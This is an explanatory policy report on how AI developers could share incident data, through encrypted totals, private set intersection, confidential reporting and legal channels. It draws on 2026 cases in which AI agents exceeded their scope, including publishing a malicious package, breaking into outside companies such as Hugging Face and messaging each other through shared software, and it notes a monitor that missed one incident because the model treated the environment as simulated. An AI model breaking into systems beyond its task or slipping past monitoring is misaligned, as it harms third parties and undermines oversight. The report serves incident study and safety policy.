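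The published investigations also produced findings that no count could contain and that give engineers specific problems to work on. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

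OpenAI's investigation pointed to other problems. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents could exchange messages through shared software. A company that responded to the July total by disconnecting its test network from the internet would have fixed the common problem but not these.

Companies may also disagree about the causes of similar incidents. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider its incidents a case of misalignment, while Anthropic decided in September that its own did involve misalignment. If the list had a category for misaligned behaviour, Google would have entered 0 and Anthropic 4, and part of the difference might come from how the companies judged their models. Somebody has to read the transcripts to find out, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, read those from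 its four incidents.

Officials also ask about causes. Two days after Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta's chief executive a letter with questions that a number could not answer. In it, the office asked about the company's containment, its real-time detection, and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

More categories would help a little. If the developers had listed "test environment supplied by an outside company" as a separate position, its July total would have been eight, which is a strong clue. But they would have needed to think of that category beforehand, and the total still wouldn't have shown which company was the supplier.

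### Matching items without showing the lists

*Private set intersection*, a different cryptographic tool, could have been used to identify the supplier. It lets organisations compare lists and learn only the items they have in common. The basic version reveals an item only if it is on every list, which is often too strict. The threshold version reveals any item that is on at least T of the lists.

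Guan, van Assen and Erkin (2024), in *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, distinguish three versions by who learns what:

- *Individual*: one member, the leader, learns which of its own items meet the threshold.
- *All*: every member learns this about its own items.
- *Collective*: every member learns all the items that meet the threshold, including ones it didn't have.

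The researchers at Delft University of Technology found no existing implementation of the collective version, so they built one from two older protocols. Suppose three developers list the email addresses behind accounts they have banned for fraud, and T is 2. Numbers stand in for the addresses here for brevity.

| Developer | Its private list | What it learns in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
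| B | 2, 4 | 2 |
| C | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 |

In the first stage, the developers take turns as leader. When A leads, the others encode their lists as *Bloom filters*, rows of zeros and ones in which each item sets a few positions to one. They use homomorphic encryption, so A can learn which of its addresses are on at least one other list without seeing the lists.

In the second stage, the developers combine their results using a *private set union*, which merges lists without revealing who contributed what. The output is addresses 2 and 3. B now knows to look out for address 3, which it had never seen. Nobody learns anything about addresses 1, 4 or 5, which each appeared on only one list.

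Each developer sees its own first-stage result. Guan and colleagues prove that this gives it no extra information, because it could work out the same result by checking which items in the final output are on its own list.

They timed the system on a laptop, with T set to just over half of an odd number of members. The figures are in minutes:

| Items per list | 5 members | 7 members | 9 members |
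|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| 256 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 22.6 |
| 512 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 43.7 |
| 1,024 | 22.2 | 49.7 | 91.7 |

The first stage took nearly all the time, and the union never took more than eight seconds. Guan and colleagues conclude that the first stage is still too slow for practical threat sharing, where lists often have millions of entries. If the time kept growing in proportion to list length, five members with a million items each would need about 15 days on the same laptop. Five AI developers comparing a few hundred serious cases would need minutes.

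Privacy is a bigger problem for such a small group. If an item appears in the output and some colluding members know that none of them had it, they can narrow down who did. With seven members and a threshold of four, three colluders who lack an item know that all four of the others have it. Guan and colleagues therefore require that, for m members and c possible colluders,

T > c and m > T + c

If one of the five developers is curious, the threshold T can be 2 or 3. If any two might collude, the group can't meet this standard, because T would have to be a whole number greater than 2 and less than 3.

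The protocol also assumes that members list only items they have. With T at 2, a dishonest developer could add a guess to its own list, and if the guess appeared in the output, the developer would know that another member has it. Guan and colleagues argue that organisations sharing threat data have less incentive to cheat, but commercial rivals may have more.

### What developers could match

Encrypted aggregation is probably most useful for matching attackers' accounts. A fraud ring that loses its account at one developer can open another elsewhere, and developers share an interest in noticing. They would have to match something the ring uses at both companies, such as an email or IP address, and format it identically, because "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" produce different encodings. A match would only be a lead, since many innocent people can share one IP address.

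Preuveneers and Joosen, in *Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*, added private set intersection to MISP, the threat-sharing platform described earlier. This lets an organisation see which attack indicators it has in common with another before either shares its full records. They also tested a version in which a third party does the matching, which needed less computation but requires both sides to trust that party not to collude. They caution that many comparisons may find nothing, because earlier research found little overlap between different sources of threat data, and that EU law can treat an internet address as personal data.

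Matching details by hand helped OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had left on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in. It had also come across the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

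Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. If it had already found the server name by then, and OpenAI had listed its own server names for automatic matching, the two companies could have found the link up to four days earlier. But this would have required the group to include companies that AI models might attack, as well as the developers.

Matching could also have identified Irregular. If each developer had listed the outside suppliers involved in its incidents, Irregular would have been on all four lists by the end of July, and a threshold of two would have revealed it. A fifth developer with no known incidents would then have learned which tests to check. In practice, Irregular already knew about the problem and contacted its customers. The method would be more useful if a supplier didn't know about a problem or preferred not to disclose it.

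Private set intersection finds only exact matches. It can find a shared supplier, account or software flaw, but not a shared mistake without a standard name, because two engineers are unlikely to describe it in identical words.

### Why ten incidents are too few to train a model

In principle, developers could train a shared model on their encrypted records to find less obvious patterns, as the MISP framework did with public data. But they have only ten incidents to train on, compared with about a million entries for the framework.

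Suppose five of the ten incidents were serious, and the developers record 20 yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it happened at a weekend. Suppose also that none of these facts is related to severity. The chance that a given fact sorts at least nine of the ten incidents correctly by luck is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%, if either answer can count as the sign of a serious incident. With 20 facts, there is a 35% chance that at least one does so. A model trained on these records could easily pick up a false link between weekends and severity, and the developers couldn't inspect each other's records to discover the error.

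Since nine of the ten incidents happened in one supplier's tests, the model might also learn to recognise only that supplier's tests. Collecting more transcripts wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and still found only four incidents of this severity. Encrypted training makes more sense for common events, such as attempted fraud.

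### A reader who sees the reports

Aviation takes the simpler approach of letting a trusted party read the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near-misses, and NASA publishes the lessons without naming anyone.

*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, explains why pilots use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA is neither their employer nor their regulator, and it cannot punish them. It protects their identity, and a pilot who reports promptly gets limited immunity for an accidental violation. The reports stay confidential, but anyone can read the system's database and its safety bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

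Accascina once filed a report after briefly entering restricted airspace near an airport. Another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message, and Accascina mistook "remain clear" for "you are cleared". An encrypted count would record this as one airspace violation. The full report shows that two phrases with opposite meanings can sound alike on a busy frequency, which controllers and pilots can act on.

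A similar reader for AI incidents would have received eight reports about Irregular's tests by the end of July, and could have seen they described the same fault. It could have warned every developer to check that its supposedly offline tests really were offline. It could also have merged duplicate reports, asked about unclear ones, and used the same definition of an incident throughout, none of which an encrypted sum can do. If OpenAI had reported what its team saw in May, the warning might have gone out in June.

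| Method | What it reveals | What it could have added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted total | Number of incidents in each category | On 10 August, that three incidents were still undisclosed |
| Threshold private set intersection | Items on enough members' lists | By the end of July, that Irregular was a common factor |
| Model trained on encrypted records | Patterns across many records | Nothing reliable |
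| Trusted reader of confidential reports | Causes and lessons | By early August, what had gone wrong in the tests and how to prevent it |

The aviation system has advantages that AI developers would lack. There are so many pilots that removing the name from a report usually hides who wrote it. With only four or five developers, a description of the model or the test could easily identify the company. Pilots also often know when they have made a mistake, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Neither confidential reports nor totals can include an incident that nobody has reported.

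Accascina's essay is mainly a response to a proposal for an AI equivalent, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which a working group has drafted for the Linux Foundation. Accascina supports the idea but objects that companies could keep the lessons within a closed network, and proposes making reports confidential and lessons public by default.

Developers could also use a reader and an encrypted count together. If they had sent a reader four reports in July while their encrypted counts added up to nine, the reader would have known that five were missing. This works only if companies still count the incidents they are unwilling to describe.

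## Why developers would or would not take part

Large AI developers have shared some safety information privately since 2025, and industry groups and the US government proposed further channels in 2026. In all of these arrangements, someone reads what a company sends. None of the public descriptions mentions current or planned use of encrypted aggregation.

### Existing and proposed channels

The oldest channel is the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives, such as improving safeguards or testing models. All nine concern safety or security, so a member may use a rival's disclosure to fix its own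 model but not to compete for customers.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms but has given no figures. It plans to invite other frontier developers to join.

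OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the Forum during the break-ins of 2026, but they don't seem to have used the agreement to warn each other. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's public announcement. Members may have exchanged private warnings, but if so, those warnings did not prompt Anthropic to search.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the proposal that Accascina criticised, would cover incidents more directly. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance announced it on 4 August. Nvidia convened the alliance, which has more than 120 member organisations. Under the draft, organisations would report AI security incidents and near-misses in confidence and analyse them together. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance. No single vendor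 would control the findings. In August SAFE was still inviting design proposals, so it had no record of use.

The US government is building its own reporting system. President Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in late September, after the break-ins. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the system, through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Developers can also send voluntary notices under the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency).

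| Channel | Participants | Content | Who sees it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six developers | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Members, for safety purposes only | Since March 2025 |
| SAFE | Open to the wider industry | Security incidents and near-misses | Reports confidential, lessons published | None by August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force's system | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | US government | In design in October 2026 |
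| Notices to NIST, the NSA and CISA | Any developer that volunteers | Control incidents and near-misses | US officials | Guidance issued in October 2026 |

### Rivals and embarrassment

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Encryption helps most with competitive disadvantage, because a rival that sees only a total can't learn how an incident happened or which unreleased model caused it.

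The Forum's members already tell one another about vulnerabilities. A new jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a company that shares one can expect something useful in return. Members have little reason to share how often their own agents broke into other organisations, because that figure mostly reflects on the company that supplies it. An encrypted count would suit this kind of information better, although with about five contributors, members could still deduce a lot from the total.

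Encryption also spares developers embarrassment, as long as they all keep their own counts private. But developers with good records have a reason to disclose theirs. In the earlier example, developers A to E had 4, 0, 7, 2 and 0 break-ins and published a total of 13. B and E could each gain by announcing their zero. The remaining three would then share 13 break-ins, an average of 4.3, so D would look better if it disclosed its two. That would leave 11 between A and C, an average of 5.5, so A would look better if it disclosed its four, which would reveal that C had seven.

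Economists call this *unravelling*. It might well stop early in practice, because announcing zero incidents invites questions about how hard a company looked for them. The group could also forbid members from announcing their own counts, but a rule against disclosing incidents would be hard to defend in public.

### Lawsuits and internal records

Encryption gives a developer almost no protection in lawsuits, because the developer still holds its own records. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called *discovery*. These could include the incident reports, the count, and the rules used to calculate the count.

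Taking part could make a developer's position in a lawsuit slightly worse, because it would create a one-page table recording, for example, that the developer's agents entered outside systems seven times that quarter. Otherwise, a plaintiff's lawyers might have to read and interpret 200 scattered tickets to find that out.

Companies sometimes try to protect an investigation from disclosure by having their lawyers commission it in preparation for litigation, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A quarterly industry count has an obvious business purpose, so it would be hard to protect on these grounds.

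Legislation can give developers more protection. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses through discovery. They can still obtain the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI could protect the incident count and discussion of it while leaving the transcripts available to the courts.

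The size of this risk depends on whether plaintiffs could win. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* on 10 October that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts thought US law might not cover agents that act on their own.

### Regulators and the promise of leniency

An encrypted total doesn't identify any developer to a regulator, but a regulator with the power to demand records can ask a developer for its own count. Preparing that count may also start a legal reporting deadline, if the developer finds during its quarterly review that an event it had dismissed was a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will rationally share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting requirements.

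US officials changed their approach to this problem within a month. In October, the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". On 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an administration official, who is unnamed because the meeting was private.

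It is unclear who would benefit from the advice. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the advice as covering companies that are affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and report in good faith. On that reading, Hugging Face, as the victim of OpenAI's agents, would qualify, but OpenAI might not.

A follow-up White House memo dated 7 December tells agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Agencies are to propose ways of easing liability,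 so a company's protection will depend on what each agency does.

A federal agency can decide not to punish a company, but that wouldn't stop a private lawsuit or a case brought by a state. Leniency also requires the agency to know who has reported, so a developer that only contributes to an encrypted total would probably get none. To qualify, it would have to show the agency its count, which it joined the scheme to avoid doing. A developer worried mainly about federal regulators might therefore do better to report to them directly.

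### The law on sharing cyber threat information

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from liability when they share cyber threat data with the government or one another under its procedures. It also exempts such exchanges from competition law and restricts regulators' use of the data.

The Act might protect some AI incident reports but probably not the counts. It covers *cyber threat indicators*, which include methods of defeating security controls and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). A developer could argue that a description of how its agent got into another company's network is an indicator, but a count such as seven break-ins doesn't describe a method. The Act would be an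 even worse fit for incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent submitting real visa applications.

The Act's future is also uncertain. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it several times. It next expires on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants a renewal without conditions.

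*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that House leaders introduced a stopgap spending bill on 8 December that includes a further extension of the Act. Paul is due to give up the chair next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate, which may make a longer renewal easier. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it lapses. But the members of a group that publishes quarterly figures could be protected in some quarters and not in others.

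### Competition law and pooled figures

Competitors can break competition law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price, because the information may help them to behave alike. From the 1990s, many US companies relied on a *safe harbour* in federal guidelines for health care, which lawyers also applied to other industries. The agencies would normally not challenge a survey of prices or costs if:

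- a third party ran it
- the data was more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each figure
- no company accounted for more than 25% of a figure
- readers could not work out what any one company had supplied

A small group of AI developers would almost never have met these conditions. In the example, C had 54% of the 13 break-ins and A had 31%. If one of five developers has no incidents, the other four can stay within the 25% limit only if their counts are identical, and if two have none, at least one of the other three must exceed it. The three-month rule would also have delayed the reconstructed total for July from 10 August until the end of October.

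The safe harbour no longer exists. The Department of Justice withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, describing them as too permissive on information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Officials were concerned that modern software could extract competitively useful information even from old or aggregated data. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies then had to judge each exchange by how sensitive the information is, how concentrated the industry is, how old the figures are and whether they are public.

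Incident counts should do fairly well on the most important of these tests, because they aren't prices, wages or production plans. The same two agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Sharing the denominators is riskier, since the amount of testing may show how close a company is to a release. The small number of leading developers also adds to the risk.

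How the developers use the totals may matter more. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model after seeing a bad total is unlikely to break competition law. If several developers agree to delay their models, they have agreed to restrict supply, and a good motive might not be a defense. The Frontier Model Forum designed its own sharing arrangements to comply with competition law, so its lawyers have presumably dealt with similar questions.

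### Staff time and the record of Automated Indicator Sharing

Encryption would create work for developers, who would still have to classify incidents, check one another's definitions and give auditors access. Somebody would also have to maintain the software. The October guidance already calls for developers to investigate and write up each control incident, so much of the extra work would be translating those records. A company might accept this work if it expected to learn something. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that low cost and legal protection aren't enough to keep organisations involved.

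Since 2016, CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange machine-readable threat data. Participation rose to 304 organisations in 2020, then halved in a year. It was down to 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

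The 2015 Act's legal protections were in force throughout this decline. AIS also kept a company's identity from other federal bodies unless the company consented. Fear of exposure may still have kept some organisations from joining, but it doesn't easily explain why so many participants left.

The inspector general's 2024 findings point to more ordinary causes. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* recounts that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping members and stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. The number of threat indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data.

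The volume recovered in 2024, rising from about 1 million indicators to more than 10 million, but a single participant was again responsible. A cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. A count of AI incidents could depend on one developer in the same way, and the encryption would hide that dependence. If the only company that searched its transcripts thoroughly left the group, the total would fall and readers might think that AI had become safer.

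More participants didn't guarantee better information either. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress on the quality of AIS information in 2019 and 2020, while membership was still growing. An earlier review by several inspectors general, summarised by Mondaq, identified other barriers. AIS sent everyone the same all-inclusive feed, classified information was hard to move into unclassified systems, and some agencies were reluctant to pass on what they had received. The last two are problems of government secrecy.

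Some evidence favours AIS. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General concluded that sharing of cyber threat information, through AIS and other channels, improved in 2023 and 2024. Participants who spoke to the Homeland Security inspector general said AIS was useful, although only 10 of the 135 organisations approached gave feedback. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant.

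AIS is an imperfect comparison because it carried millions of technical details, while an AI group would publish perhaps 20 numbers a quarter, so its problem might be too little data rather than too much. A security team can block an address it receives from AIS, but it isn't obvious what an engineer should do after learning that the industry had 13 break-ins. Members who found the totals uninteresting would probably stop taking part, however private the system was.

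### Voluntary totals or mandatory reports

The main argument for encryption, made by Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, is that making sharing less risky will lead to more of it. SCRAM is the best evidence for this, since large companies contributed data on their losses, but they may have taken part as much because of the MIT team's help as because of the privacy.

If the mandatory reports and independent investigations that GovAI recommends worked well, encrypted totals would add little within the same country. A regulator that received reports from all five developers could add up the break-ins without cryptography, and could question the company that reported seven.

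The Frontier Model Forum would limit mandatory reports to clearly defined incidents and leave near-misses to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report could overwhelm officials with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow duties, but aviation works roughly this way. Operators must report accidents, while reports to NASA are voluntary. The immunity pilots get for these voluntary reports doesn't extend to accidents or crimes.

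The argument for mandatory reporting is weaker if it relies on existing laws such as California's, which state officials said did not cover the Hugging Face breach. New reporting requirements can take years to take effect. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. ExecutiveGov reports that industry groups objected to the scope of the proposed rule and that the administration delayed the rule until May 2026. Developers could start an encrypted count sooner, without waiting for Congress.

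Critics might also object that an encrypted count would shield developers from scrutiny. A company could tell legislators that it already took part in an industry reporting scheme, although nobody could use the total to hold it responsible. This objection is serious if developers offer the count as a substitute for reporting, but much less serious if they offer it as an addition, because courts and regulators could still demand the underlying records. Encryption would therefore do little harm to accountability, though company lawyers worried about those demands may find it unattractive.

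A law modelled on the patient safety act would keep some documents out of court, so legislators could reasonably demand something in return, such as mandatory reports of serious incidents. The group's rules could also state that contributing to the total never replaces a legally required report.

### Who could run the count and who should see it

Almost anyone could operate the computer that adds the ciphertexts. It is harder to maintain the list of categories, settle disputes about definitions, appoint auditors and chase late submissions.

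The Frontier Model Forum could probably start soonest, since its members include the four developers known to have had break-ins and it already has legal agreements and secure channels. However, an industry body would be judging how well its own members had counted. Its members also don't include some important developers, such as xAI and the Chinese companies. A university could take over the definitions and audits, much as MIT did for SCRAM, while the Forum handled the legal work.

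SAFE would have a broader membership and, if it follows its draft principles, more independent governance. But many organisations that build or use AI products don't train advanced models, so they would need a separate count. The Department of Homeland Security also plans an AI information sharing and analysis centre, according to ExecutiveGov. It would resemble the bodies that banks and telecoms companies already use. Developers would want to know whether the department could see anything besides the totals.

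If only one government office received the totals, the public would depend on that office to report bad news. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a recent case in which officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers in other countries might also be unwilling to send figures that only the US government could read.

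Restricting the totals to members would give companies a stronger reason to join, but it would also make the scheme look more like a private exchange between competitors and strengthen the objection that it protects them from scrutiny. It would be better to publish the totals to everyone at the same time, even though this makes free-riding easier. Members would still benefit first if their auditors' work led them to find incidents of their own.
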